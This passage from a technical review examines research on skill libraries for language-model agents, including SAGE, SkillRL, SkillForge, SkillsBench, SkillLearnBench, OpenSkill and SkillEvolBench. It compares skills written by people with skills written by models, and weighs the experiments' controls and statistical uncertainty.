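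A model could get the bonus even when the function wasn't necessary, for example by calling a stored login function in a task it would have solved anyway. Still, the bonus seems to have helped. Scenario completion was 60.7% with the bonus and 55.4% with the same pairs of tasks but no bonus. A bonus for solving both tasks, whether or not the model reused anything, gave 56.6%. Chains of three tasks did no better than pairs, at 54.8%.

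### Where SAGE's gains come from

The SAGE abstract reports 8.9% higher scenario goal completion, 26% fewer steps and 59% fewer tokens than the same model trained without a skill library using GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. The 8.9% is in percentage points, from 51.8% to 60.7% on Test-Normal, which is a relative increase of 17%. This amounts to five more of the 56 scenarios, which could easily be chance. The lead on Test-Challenge is less likely to be chance, since SAGE solved 50.1% of the tasks and GRPO 40.7%, a difference of about 39 tasks. Both results average three test runs of one trained model, so they don't show how much scores would vary if training were repeated.

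Wang, Yan and colleagues ran two further experiments that help to separate the effect of the library from the effect of the trained weights. In one, they gave the baseline the same examples from Claude before its reinforcement learning. In the other, they tested the SAGE model with its library kept empty. All the results are for Test-Normal.

| Agent | Tasks solved | Scenarios solved | Steps | Tokens |
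|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no library | 69.2% | 51.8% | 16.4 | 3,613 |
| Claude's examples, then GRPO, no library | 66.1% | 51.2% | 12.8 | 1,284 |
| SAGE, library kept empty | 71.4% | 54.8% | 16.0 | 1,937 |
| SAGE | 72.0% | 60.7% | 12.1 | 1,475 |

A model that imitated Claude and never had a skill library used even fewer tokens than SAGE, so the 59% saving in tokens does not require a library. The trained SAGE model does rely on its library, though, and takes about a third more steps and tokens without it.

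Emptying the library removes 5.9 of the 8.9 points, about two thirds of the gain in scenarios completed, but hardly changes the number of tasks solved. The agent fails about 47 tasks across 22 scenarios with the library and about 48 across 25 without it. The library makes results within a scenario more alike, perhaps because a working function helps the agent with the next task and a faulty one makes it fail.

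These tests also give the agent an advantage, because the harness is given the grouping of tasks into scenarios and offers only functions from the current scenario. When the harness instead matched tasks by shared word pairs, the agent completed almost as many scenarios (60.1%), but tasks in one scenario have nearly the same wording, which makes them easy to match. When the harness searched all the stored functions for suitable ones, the agent solved 66.3% of the tasks, fewer than with no library.

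SAGE's results also depend on the examples from Claude. When SAGE started from examples that Qwen had produced itself, it completed 53.6% of scenarios, barely more than GRPO without a library. Without any preparation, it completed 25.6%.

### SkillRL: a bank of written advice

SAGE trains a model to write its own functions. *SkillRL* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a model, Qwen2.5-7B, to follow advice written by a stronger one, OpenAI's o3. Qwen first attempts tasks before this training, and o3 turns the results into short skills. For a success, o3 describes the strategy that worked. For a failure, it describes where the attempt went wrong, what the agent should have done and a principle for avoiding the mistake.

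The skills go into a bank with two levels. General skills, such as searching every plausible place once before going back to any, are always in the prompt. Task-specific skills each cover one type of task, such as heating an object, and the harness retrieves up to six that resemble the current task. Each skill has a name, a principle of one or two sentences and a condition for using it. The skills are instructions, so they don't add any actions the agent can call.

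The agent next learns to imitate solutions in which o3 applies the skills, including 7,500 solutions for ALFWorld. It then trains by reinforcement learning with the skills in its prompt. Every five training steps, the harness checks the success rate for each task type. If a rate is below 40%, o3 reads some of the failures and adds up to three skills. The skill bank grew from 55 to 100 skills during training.

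The table gives success rates in percent on ALFWorld and WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent must buy a product that matches a description.

| Version | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no skills | 77.6 | 66.1 |
| SkillRL | 89.9 | 72.7 |
| No new skills during training | 84.4 | 70.3 |
| No general skills | 76.8 | 61.4 |
| No imitation of o3 | 65.2 | 46.5 |
| Past trajectories instead of skills | 61.7 | 50.2 |

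SkillRL scored 12.3 points higher than GRPO on ALFWorld, a lead that Xia, Chen and colleagues attribute directly to the skills. But SkillRL's model had also imitated thousands of solutions by o3, while the GRPO model, whose score comes from an earlier paper, had not. Without the imitation, SkillRL scored 12 points below GRPO, even with the skill bank and reinforcement learning. The bank seems to help only once the model has seen how to use it, and the imitation may also teach household chores directly.

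The last row is labelled as removing the skill library, but the agent received raw trajectories instead. It did much worse than the GRPO model, which had neither, so the long trajectories may have distracted it. The 28-point drop therefore overstates how much the library helps. A model with the same imitation training and an empty library would be a better control.

SkillRL also answered questions by searching for information. After training on two sets of questions, it averaged 47.1% across seven sets, compared with 43.1% for EvolveR, an earlier system that also combines stored experience with reinforcement learning. Most of this lead comes from one set with only 125 questions. When every question counts equally, as in a later calculation by Ge and colleagues, SkillRL scores 46.8% and EvolveR scores 45.8%.

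The choice of teacher mattered far more for a weak model than for a strong one. Qwen2.5-7B reached 42.5% on ALFWorld when it wrote its own skills. Kimi-K2.5, a much larger model, went from 71.2% to 88.5% with its own skills and to 91.4% with skills written by o3. A strong model can apparently learn from its own experience. However, there is no score for Kimi-K2.5 trained without a skill bank, so the improvement could come mostly from the training.

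### Skills that stop helping

SkillRL keeps adding skills while the model that uses them changes. Ge and colleagues argue that a skill which helped early in training can mislead the agent later, a pattern they call delayed obsolescence. Their system, SkillForge, starts from SkillRL's bank and keeps a fitness score for each skill:

fitness = (successful attempts with the skill in the prompt) / (all attempts with the skill in the prompt)

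A new skill is on trial until the agent has received it ten times, and then becomes active. It becomes stable if its fitness reaches 0.7 after at least 30 uses. A stable skill whose fitness falls below 0.5 becomes active again, and an active skill that falls below 0.4 is retired after 20 uses, or after 50 if it came from the original bank. Every ten training steps, a teacher model rewrites a few skills of middling fitness, using examples of their failures.

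One original skill has the agent pick up a needed object on sight. The teacher rewrote it in two ways. The version that adds a check that the object is in the inventory became stable. The other has the agent fetch the object before going to any furniture, which fails when the agent has to find the lamp first. That version's fitness fell to 0.24, and SkillForge retired it.

Ge and colleagues collected 318 such removals from several training runs. In 57% of them, the skill had once been stable. Two annotators classified the causes and found that 74.5% of the skills imposed too rigid an order of steps, while only 3.1% were redundant because they repeated what the model had already learned. Most of the skills were therefore removed because their advice was flawed, not because the model no longer needed correct advice. The flaw may have mattered less while the model was failing for other reasons.

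Fitness falls slowly because it counts a skill's whole history. A skill with 21 successes in 30 uses would have to fail 23 times in a row to drop below 0.4, so bad luck is unlikely to explain such a drop. Task difficulty is a more likely explanation, since a harmless skill for a hard type of task also collects failures. All the skills in a prompt also receive the same result, whichever of them caused it. When Ge and colleagues instead estimated each skill's separate contribution, 93% of retirement decisions stayed the same.

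Without retiring skills, SkillForge's success rate fell by only 1.0 point on ALFWorld, 2.5 on WebShop and 0.8 on the search questions. In a more informative control, SkillRL received the same number of teacher rewrites as SkillForge, but without the rules for admitting and removing skills. SkillRL's average over the three benchmarks rose from 69.8% to 70.5%, while SkillForge reached 73.2%. Managing the library therefore seems to have helped more than the extra skills, though the sizes of these effects are uncertain because each version was trained only once.

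### Taking the library away after training

SkillForge's experiments don't include a test with the library removed, so its gains could come from the skills, the model's weights or both. The survey *Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution* (2026) raises this problem for the whole approach, because a reward for finishing the task doesn't show whether the skill or the model improved.

Skills of this kind help a small model before training. In *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* (2026), Qwen3.5-4B solved 40.3% of 1,920 ALFWorld training tasks without skills and 63.2% with them. After training, the model may no longer need them. *SKILL0* (2026) withdraws skills during reinforcement learning, keeping each one only while it still improves the model's performance and lowering the number allowed until none are left. *SKILLC* (2026) reports that the resulting agent solves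 85.9% of ALFWorld tasks without skills, while its own method reaches 90.6%, also without skills. The latter score is about the same as that of SkillRL, which still uses its skill bank, and 13 points higher than that of GRPO, which was trained without one.

On ALFWorld, a skill library can help train an agent that later works without it. This is a favourable case because the game is so regular. It would be less useful to store a particular website's menu layout in the model's weights, because the layout may soon change.

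Moving skills into the weights may also make the model worse at following new ones. *Skill0.5* (2026) tested agents on ALFWorld tasks unlike those in training, with new skills in the prompt. An agent that had trained without skills in its prompt cited a new rule in its reasoning and then immediately broke it. SkillRL-type agents had a different problem, because only about 12% of their roughly 1,600 tokens of advice was relevant to the new tasks. The paper's remedy is to train general skills into the weights and leave task-specific ones in the prompt, which cuts the advice to about 214 tokens.

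On AppWorld, by contrast, SAGE lost much of its gain in scenarios when the library was removed. Its functions deal with details of the current scenario, which the model could not have learned in training, whereas SkillRL's advice is general enough for the model to learn during training.

### SkillX: a library for models that stay unchanged

In *SkillX*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) keep the model that uses the library fixed, so changes to its weights can't account for any of the gain. They argue that agents which learn alone keep rediscovering the same things and are limited by their own abilities, so one strong model should build a library for others to use. Their builder, GLM-4.6, turns trajectories into three levels of skills: plans for whole tasks, functional skills for parts of them, and atomic skills. It revises the skills after running them and invents new ones for situations missing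 from its training data.

Wang, Yu and colleagues tested the library on AppWorld and two other benchmarks of agents that call tools. They report that it consistently made weaker models more successful and efficient. This is transfer to a new model, which neither SAGE's nor SkillForge's experiments cover. The result doesn't show how much GLM-4.6, which built the library, learned from its attempts, because it may also have added knowledge it already had.

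In *SkillComposer*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters to write skills for an unchanged model with 27 billion. On τ²-Bench, a simulation of customer service, the larger model scored 83.5% without skills and 83.3% with a fixed library. It reached 88.0% when the smaller model wrote a skill for each task and revised it over repeated attempts at that task, so the extra attempts may explain part of the gain. On programming problems, the score was lower with the fixed library, at 78.0% compared with 79.7% without skills. SkillX's library may have been useful without further work because it came from a stronger model than its users, while this one came from a weaker model.

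## SkillsBench and SkillLearnBench: skill files written by people and by models

SkillsBench and SkillLearnBench both store skills as skill files and compare skills written by people with skills written by models. In both benchmarks, the skills written by people help far more. SkillX and SkillComposer did not compare their model-written libraries with skills written by people.

### What a skill file contains and how an agent loads it

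The AI company Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025, and other agent platforms have since adopted it. A skill is a folder with one required file, SKILL.md. A skill for estimating flood risk might look like this:

```
flood-frequency/
    SKILL.md
    scripts/fit_distribution.py
    references/data_sources.md
```

SKILL.md starts with a header containing the skill's name and a one-line description (such as "Estimate how often a river floods from gauge records"), followed by the instructions.

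The agent loads a skill in stages, a design known as progressive disclosure. At first the harness shows the model only the name and description of each available skill. If a description seems relevant, the model opens that skill's SKILL.md, which adds the instructions to its prompt. It then reads the reference documents or runs the scripts as needed. An agent with fifty skills therefore has fifty descriptions in its prompt, but only the instructions it has opened. However, it has to decide whether to open a skill from the name and description alone.

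Most skill files contain no learned actions, because they have no code to call. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted about two million public skills in spring 2026 and downloaded 767,430 of them. About 60% consisted of a SKILL.md file alone. The median SKILL.md had roughly 1,200 tokens.

### SkillsBench: the same task with and without skills

SkillsBench has 87 tasks from eight fields, including science, finance, office work and software. Li and colleagues estimate that 81 of them would take a specialist more than an hour. Each task comes with a container holding its data, a reference solution, one or more curated skills and a verifier made of test scripts.

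Skills may not include the task's file names, constants or expected outputs, or the exact commands that solve it, because a skill that contained the answer would make the comparison meaningless. An automated check and human reviewers enforce this. The task instructions also never specify which skill to use.

Li and colleagues tested 18 pairs of a model and a harness, with three runs per task in each condition, for a total of 9,396 runs. Curated skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 pairs improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. The table shows seven of the pairs.

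| Model and harness | No skills | Curated skills | Gain (pp) | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in OpenHands | 51.5% | 67.3% | 15.8 | 32.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenHands | 45.7% | 54.1% | 8.4 | 15.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 60.8% | 24.8 | 38.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in OpenHands | 33.8% | 52.8% | 19.0 | 28.7% |
| GLM 5.1 in OpenHands | 32.7% | 58.4% | 25.7 | 38.1% |
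| MiniMax M2.7 in OpenHands | 18.1% | 34.9% | 16.8 | 20.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in OpenHands | 16.0% | 20.1% | 4.1 | 4.9% |

The last column is the normalized gain, a measure from physics education research:

g = (p_skill − p_none) / (1 − p_none)

Here p_skill and p_none are the pass rates with and without skills, so g is the share of failures that the skills removed. MiniMax M2.7 gained one point more than GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.5 had fewer failures without skills. Skills removed about a third of GPT-5.5's failures and a fifth of MiniMax's. The measure can exaggerate small gains when the pass rate is already high. An agent that goes from 90% to 95% has the same normalized gain as one that goes from 10% to 55%.

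The smallest gain, 4.1 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, could be due to chance, since its standard error is at least 3 points. The average gain is much less likely to be due to chance.

The harness affects how often a model uses its skills. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened a skill in 90% of its runs in Gemini CLI but in only 54% in OpenHands. In OpenHands it solved 69% of the tasks when it opened a skill. By subtraction, it solved about 34% when it didn't open one, the same as when it had no skills available. Finding the skills may well have been the bottleneck for Gemini 3.1 Pro in OpenHands, although Li and colleagues conclude that it usually isn't.

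Skills lowered the average score on 13 of the 87 tasks. The largest drop was 7.4 points, or four of the 54 runs per condition, so some of these drops are probably due to chance. The largest gains are far larger than chance would explain. Without skills, no agent could compare hedge funds' holdings from their regulatory filings, but the pass rate was 68.5% with a skill that explained how to fetch and read the filings.

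### What the 16.6 points measure

The gain applies to tasks chosen because skills help with them. Reviewers rejected a task if agents did about equally well with and without its skills. The skills are also unusually good, averaging 10.1 on a 12-point quality scale, compared with 6.2 for public skills in general.

It is also hard to tell whether a skill provides expertise or describes the answer. Li and colleagues studied the ten tasks with the largest gains and found that some of the skills for those tasks specified the exact file format that the verifier inspects, or a mathematical property that it tests. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, object that the skills fit their tasks too closely. One task is to find the days on which rivers flooded. Its three skills explain how to download the water levels, where to find the flood thresholds and how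 to count the days, which together come close to a full solution. A specialist might well write the same instructions for a colleague, but they would help less with a different question about rivers.

### Skills that models write before attempting the task

On three of the pairs, Li and colleagues also had models write their own skills. In one session, the agent received the task and Anthropic's skill-creator, a skill that explains how to write skills. It had to write skill files without solving the task. In a new session, the agent attempted the task with only those files.

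| Harness and model | No skills | Model's own skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The models did 8.1 to 11.5 points worse with their own skills than with none. Li and colleagues read a small number of trajectories and found several causes:

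- Agents often ignored the files. In ten of the twelve trajectories examined from Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never listed, read or mentioned them.
- In Claude Code, writing and solving took place within the same run, and on one task the writing left no room for the solution.
- Some files contained confident mistakes. One told the agent to convert the units of a 3D scan, which made the calculated mass wrong by a factor of a thousand. (Li and colleagues later changed this task's verifier to accept that reading of the units as well.)

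These causes don't fully explain the results. A file the agent never opens can't mislead it, so the loss of more than 11 points with Codex and Gemini CLI must come largely from something else. A few runs are missing, but they account for only one to three points even if all of them count as failures. The experiment shows that this procedure lowered scores, but not how useful the files would have been if agents had read them.

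The agent also wrote its skills before attempting the task and did not repair them afterwards, so they did not draw on experience. LearnAct drafts its first functions in much the same way but later repairs them.

In an earlier version of *SkillsBench*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) reported that self-written skills lowered scores by only 1.3 points on average. The difference from the later version doesn't show that newer models are worse at writing skills, because the earlier version had 84 tasks and older models, and it averaged five pairs instead of three. The agent also wrote its notes and solved the task in one session, so it could hardly overlook them. Curated skills had almost the same effect as in the later version, raising the average from 24.3% to 40.6%.

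Jiang and colleagues called for these results to be replicated on other benchmarks. *FinSkillBench* (2026), which covers investment management, also found that self-written skills usually didn't help on the first attempt. But its agents had to write a skill, reload it and solve the task within 12 turns, so writing the skill left fewer turns for the task. *FinSkillBench* notes that such skills might still be useful if agents could test and correct them over several tasks.

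### SkillLearnBench: four ways for a model to write a skill

In *SkillLearnBench*, Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave models more ways to write a skill and tested each skill on several versions of its task. The benchmark has 20 tasks, 17 of them adapted from SkillsBench, and 100 instances in total. Instances of the same task differ in details such as the input data or the wording of the question. A model writes the skills after seeing the task description and one instance. A separate agent then uses them on all the task's instances, most of which the writer has not seen.

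Zhong and colleagues compared four methods:

- One-Shot: the model writes the skills in a single pass.
- Self Feedback: the model tries the task with its first draft, reads its own trajectory and revises the skills.
- Teacher Feedback: after a failed attempt, the model asks questions of a teacher that can see the human-written skill. The teacher gives hints without revealing the text. The model can revise the skills twice.
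- Skill Creator: the model follows Anthropic's procedure, which includes analysing the task, looking for edge cases and running automated checks on the finished file.

Six models wrote skills with each method, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted the tasks in every case. It solved 10.2% of the instances without skills and 74.5% with human-written ones. For each method, the table gives its success rate with the model-written skills and the share of the gap between those two scores that they closed.

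| Method | Average over six writers | Share of gap closed | Best writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-Shot | 30.4% | 32% | 38.8% |
| Self Feedback | 31.1% | 33% | 38.0% |
| Teacher Feedback | 27.5% | 27% | 34.8% |
| Skill Creator | 27.3% | 27% | 38.5% |

Zhong and colleagues report that the best method closes about 45% of the gap. That figure corresponds to the best of the 24 combinations of method and writer, which scored 38.8%. On average, no method closes more than a third of the gap.

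The best combination was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with One-Shot, a method that uses no feedback. The methods' averages are also too close to rank with only 20 tasks. The main results therefore give little evidence that models wrote better skills after trying the task.

Agents read most of these skills, unlike those in SkillsBench's self-written condition. They used 84% of the Skill Creator files and 71% of the One-Shot files. The skills' content seems to have been a larger problem. The models' skills covered only 37% to 41% of the key points needed for the tasks, compared with 93% for the human-written ones, although the list of key points came partly from the human-written skills. At least 98.9% of the skills from each method contained instructions and no scripts, while about a third of the human-written skills included scripts.

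Stronger models did not reliably write better skills. In its skill for a task about Pacific earthquakes, Claude Opus 4.6 hard-coded the name of the tectonic plate and the map projection. The weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote code that searched the data for the right column, so its skill could also handle other versions of the task.

### Drift under self-feedback

Zhong and colleagues extended the two feedback methods to four rounds on three office tasks, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the writer. Under Self Feedback, success rose after the first revision and then fell sharply, and the agent's steps became less like those of a successful run. Under Teacher Feedback, success kept rising through the fourth round. Zhong and colleagues conclude that revision needs information from outside the model.

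This is plausible, but the evidence comes from one model on three tasks with 17 instances. In the main results, which cover all the tasks and six writers, Teacher Feedback did slightly worse than One-Shot. The teacher could also read the human-written skill, so its hints passed on some of what people already knew, and an agent working alone would have no such source.

### How the choice of tasks affects the gap

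One-Shot raised the success rate by 20 points on SkillLearnBench, whereas skills that models wrote for themselves lowered scores by 8 to 11 points on SkillsBench. The choice of tasks is probably one reason for the difference.

SkillLearnBench includes an instance only if a fixed agent without skills solves it in at most half of ten runs. This removes most of the cases in which a bad skill could do harm, because a success rate that is already low can't fall much further. Where agents had some success without skills, skills written by models were less helpful. On travel planning, for instance, the success rate fell from 40% without skills to between 3% and 17% with skills from the four methods, though this task has only five instances.

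The gain would also be smaller on an ordinary mix of tasks. Suppose an agent already solves 60 of 100 tasks reliably, and skills make no difference to those. If skills raise its success on the other 40 tasks from 10% to 31%, as Self Feedback did on average, its overall gain is about 8 percentage points instead of 21.

A second admission rule favours the human-written skills. The benchmark includes an instance only if the agent, or a stronger one, solves it at least once with the human-written skill. It has no such requirement for the models' skills. Without this rule, people's skills would probably still score higher, but by a smaller margin than 74.5% to 31%.

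### Rewriting an expert's skill without feedback

A model can also try to improve a skill written by an expert. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, had six models do this thirty times in a row. In each round, the model received the current text, a one-sentence topic, and instructions to find and fix problems. It never saw a task or a test result. The same model then used the rewritten skill.

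On SkillsBench, the average pass rate fell from 40.2% to 25.7%, and every model lost between 10.3 and 23.0 points. The starting point differs from Li and colleagues' 50.5% because each task had only one skill in this experiment. The first rewrite alone lowered the average by 7.1 points, which matters more in practice because few people would let a model rewrite a file thirty times without testing it. The skills ended up no better than having none on a set of logic questions, and slightly worse on a set of medical calculations.

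To find out what the skills had lost, Guo and colleagues split each expert skill into items, such as paragraphs, list entries and blocks of code, and had each model write ten skills of its own from the topic alone. After thirty rounds, the models had kept 84.2% of the expert items that appeared in all ten of their own skills, but only 23.1% of the items that appeared in none of them and so came only from the expert.

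Guo and colleagues then put lost items back into the final versions. The table shows average scores in percent.

| Benchmark | Expert's skill | After 30 rewrites | Familiar items restored | Unfamiliar items restored | All restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench | 40.2 | 25.7 | 30.1 | 34.5 | 35.8 |
| LogicBench | 86.2 | 71.4 | 75.0 | 80.4 | 80.6 |
| MedCalc-Bench | 89.7 | 78.7 | 80.0 | 83.1 | 84.4 |

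"Familiar" items are those that the model had included in at least one of its ten skills. On SkillsBench, restoring the unfamiliar items recovered 8.8 points, twice as much as restoring the familiar ones. Restoring everything added little more, so the amount of text doesn't seem to be the main reason for the gain. This also suggests that skills that models write from a topic alone help so little because they mostly contain what the model would have done without them.

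Marking the unfamiliar items in the original skill and telling the agent to follow them closely raised scores by 4.8 points on average. This is weaker evidence, because the gains amount to between one and eleven tasks out of 87, and nearly half of the total gain came from one model.

The results apply to rewriting without tests. *SkillRevise* (2026) describes a system that revises a model-written skill using evidence from runs, tests each new version and keeps the best one. The system can therefore discard a harmful rewrite, which was impossible in Guo and colleagues' experiment.

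### Finding a skill among 34,000

SkillsBench puts the right skills in the agent's folder, but outside a benchmark an agent may have to search for them. A collection of 34,000 skills is too large to list in a prompt, since descriptions of 30 tokens each would total about a million tokens.

Liu and colleagues collected 34,198 public skills and tested three models on 84 SkillsBench tasks under progressively harder conditions. These are the pass rates of Claude Opus 4.6.

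| What the agent received | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Curated skills, with orders to load them all | 55.4% |
| Curated skills, loaded if the agent chose to | 51.2% |
| Curated skills mixed with irrelevant ones | 43.5% |
| Search of the collection, curated skills included | 40.1% |
| Search of the collection, curated skills removed | 38.4% |
| No skills | 35.4% |

The agent lost 11.9 points of the 20-point benefit before it had to search for skills, when it only had to choose among those in its own folder, some of which were irrelevant. It loaded all the curated skills in 49% of runs when the folder held no other skills, and in 31% when it did. The best search method, in which the agent rewrites its queries and inspects the results, ranked about two thirds of the curated skills in the top five.

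The last step, removing the curated skills from the collection, lowered the scores of the other two models more. Kimi K2.5 scored 19.8% with the skills it found and 21.8% without any, and Qwen3.5-397B scored 19.7% with them and 20.5% without. These results show no sign of a benefit from the skills, though the differences are too small to show that the skills did harm.

Adapting skills to the task can help. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a general test of agents that work in a command line, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 57.7% to 65.5% when it searched for skills and rewrote them for the task. Unlike the models in Guo and colleagues' experiment, it could explore the task before rewriting the skills.

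### OpenSkill: looking things up and writing practice tests

The strongest evidence that models can write good skill files comes from Yan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSkill*. Their system never sees the benchmark's tests while it writes a skill. It gets feedback from tests of its own:

1. The agent reads the task and inspects its files, then searches documentation, code repositories and the web for relevant knowledge.
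2. It also collects facts that can be used to check an answer, such as the number of rows in a public dataset or the documented output format of a program.
3. The agent drafts one to four skills, while a separate model session turns the collected facts into practice tests.
4. The agent runs the task with its skills. If it fails a practice test, it revises the skills, and it searches again if it lacks some piece of knowledge. It has up to three rounds of revision.
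5. A new agent attempts the task with the finished skills, and only then does the benchmark's verifier run.

The table gives average scores on the earlier, eleven-field version of SkillsBench.

| Skills | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5% | 25.0% |
| Written in a single pass | 23.9% | 32.2% |
| Skill Creator | 34.7% | 29.2% |
| OpenSkill | 43.6% | 42.1% |
| Written by people | 44.5% | 44.8% |

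OpenSkill's skills came within three points of skills written by people with both models. This fits Guo and colleagues' explanation, because documentation can supply what the model would not have written by itself. It also shows that the poor results of self-written skills in SkillsBench are not a fixed limit on what models can write.

The scores are hard to compare across experiments on the same benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 without skills scored 25.5% here, 30.6% in the earlier version of *SkillsBench* and 35.4% in Liu and colleagues' tests, all in Claude Code. Writing skill files in a single pass raised GPT-5.2's score by 7.2 points here but lowered it by 5.6 points in the earlier *SkillsBench*. Differences in set-up can evidently change scores by more than the effects that these papers measure, so only comparisons within one experiment are reliable.

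Even within this experiment, it is unclear how much the skill files contributed. None of the other automated methods could search the web or write practice tests from what it found. A useful control would let an agent do the same research and practice, then submit its answer without saving a skill file, at the same cost. If it did as well, the gain would come from the preparation and not from storing the result as a skill.

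OpenSkill also writes a new set of skills for each task, and it can see that task's instructions and files as it does so. Yan and colleagues report that the skills work for other models, but the main results don't show whether they help with other tasks. Testing that would require an agent to learn from a series of tasks and carry its skills from one to the next.

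## SkillEvolBench and ContinualSkillBench: whether skills help on later tasks

SkillEvolBench (May 2026) and ContinualSkillBench (August 2026) test whether the skills an agent writes on earlier tasks help it on later ones. SkillEvolBench freezes the skill library before the test, while ContinualSkillBench lets the agent keep learning, so each task tests the earlier skills and gives the agent a chance to write new ones. Both benchmarks also test an agent that keeps its past experience without turning it into skills. If that agent does equally well, the skill files add nothing beyond the experience itself.

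### Three learning tasks, then three tests

*SkillEvolBench* (Lei, Wan and colleagues, 2026) contains 180 tasks covering six kinds of work: fixing code, calling web services, processing data, converting documents, summarising research, and handling email and calendars. Each kind has five families of six tasks, and the tasks in a family share one procedure. In the family below, the procedure is to collect all the results from a web service that returns them one page at a time.

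| Role | Task | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| Learning 1 | Export all users | Nothing; the pages have numbers |
| Learning 2 | Fix a program that reads a stream of events | Each page points to the next one, and pages vary in size |
| Learning 3 | Export orders while new ones arrive | New rows can shift old ones to another page |
| Changed context | Export a product catalogue | The agent has to notice that there are pages |
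| Tempting shortcut | Collect all the monthly reports | The page count in the first response is unreliable |
| Combination | Merge the orders of two regions | The agent also has to retry failed requests and sort the result |

The agent first works through the 15 learning tasks for one kind of work. After the first task in each family, the same model, in a separate call, reads a condensed record of the attempt and the verifier's feedback and writes a skill file. After each of the other two tasks in the family, it revises the file if the agent failed. The harness then freezes the library and runs the 15 tests. Finally, the agent repeats the learning tasks with the frozen library.

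A skill can work on the learning tasks and still fail the tests. Suppose it tells the agent to read the number of pages from the first response and fetch that many. This could be enough to export the users, but the agent would miss some of the monthly reports. A better skill would have the agent keep fetching pages until there are no more results.

### Better on repeated tasks, but not on new ones

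Without skills, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 35 of the 90 learning tasks and 34 of the 90 tests. With skills from its own experience, it solved 44 of the learning tasks when it repeated them, a gain of 10.0 percentage points, but 29 of the tests, a loss of 5.6 points. The standard error of each difference is about 7 points, so neither is conclusive alone. Across all ten models, such skills raised the average on repeated tasks by 4.0 points and lowered it on the tests by 2.6 points. Eight models did worse on the tests and one did better.

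The gain on repeated tasks is unsurprising, because the model wrote the skills after seeing attempts at those same tasks and the verifier's comments on them. On a benchmark that measured only this gain, the agents would have appeared to learn something useful.

With skills, the ten models together solved 23 fewer of the 900 tests, and tests with a tempting shortcut account for 16 of the 23. This fits the idea that the skills were too narrow, like the one that relies on the page count, but a drop of 16 in 300 attempts could also be chance.

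The table gives the average share of tests solved by the ten models under different conditions. If attempts were independent, the standard error of the difference between two rows would be about 2.3 points.

| What the agent received | Tests solved |
|---|---|
| Nothing from earlier tasks | 34.7% |
| Skills from experience, revised after failures | 32.1% |
| Skills from experience, revised after every learning task | 35.1% |
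| The same, with extra files required | 33.6% |
| Skills written by people, never revised | 32.2% |
| Skills written by people, revised after every learning task | 35.5% |
| The same, with extra files required | 34.7% |
| Records of past attempts | 37.6% |

The human-written skills lowered the average by 2.4 points when nobody revised them, whereas those in SkillsBench raised it. Lei and colleagues deliberately left gaps in theirs, so each skill covered the first task of its family but not the harder ones. An incomplete skill may do more harm than good if the agent relies on it for tasks it doesn't cover.

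Lei and colleagues also tested whether the skill files were too small. In the rows with extra files, every revision had to add or update a script, a reference document or a template. The libraries grew, but the average scores fell slightly. The effect varied between models: with skills from experience, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 37.8% to 40.0% when it had to write the extra files, while Gemini 3 Flash fell from 36.7% to 27.8%.

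### Why past attempts might be more useful than skills

Agents that received records of their past attempts had the best average on the tests. Lei and colleagues conclude that turning an attempt into a skill discards details needed for later tasks. For example, a record might include the exact request that worked and the error that came before it, while the skill contains only an instruction to fetch every page.

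This can explain why skills did worse than records, but not why some did worse than giving the agent nothing. A summary that only leaves out details should at worst be useless. To lower the score, it has to mislead the agent, distract it or use up effort that the task needed. The records were also incomplete, since a program kept only the first four and last eight events of each attempt, plus events that mentioned errors, skills or test results, and dropped the model's recorded reasoning. But the program only cut text, so it couldn't add a mistaken general rule, as a model writing a skill can.

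The two kinds of agent also received their experience differently. The harness gave one kind up to three records, each up to about 8,000 tokens long and always from the right family, while agents with skills had to pick the right file from a library covering several families. Some of the difference in their results may therefore come from finding the skill rather than from its content. Putting the right family's skill directly into the prompt would test this.

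The combination tests are evidence against that explanation. They require procedures from more than one family, and only the agents with skills could look up what they had learned in other families. The agents with records still had the best average, 25.7%, compared with 22.0% for agents with nothing from earlier tasks.

The records' lead could also be due to chance. Records scored 2.5 points higher than skills revised after every learning task, a difference of about one standard error. They scored 5.5 points higher than skills revised only after failures. That gap is less likely to be chance, but those skills could leave out what the agent had done right. So *SkillEvolBench* provides good evidence that skills were no better than records, but weaker evidence that they were worse.

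Past trajectories don't always help more than written skills. SkillRL's small model did much worse with trajectories, perhaps because long ones distract a small model more than they distract the large models in SkillEvolBench.

### A hundred tasks in a row

SkillEvolBench gives an agent only three tasks to learn each procedure from. ContinualSkillBench has much longer sequences, with 100 tasks each in law, finance, healthcare, mathematics and office work. Guan and colleagues took the tasks from existing benchmarks and arranged them from easy to hard. Within each difficulty level, tasks that a model had judged likely to help with many others come first. In finance, for example, an early task is to find how much cash a company held in two different years, a later one is to find a growth rate, and task 81 is to write a program that calculates a company's cost of capital.

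The tasks are related, but less closely than those in a SkillEvolBench family. Guan and colleagues had a model list the main skills each task requires. On average, 35.5% of a task's skills had come up earlier in the sequence, and 69.5% of tasks needed at least one such skill.

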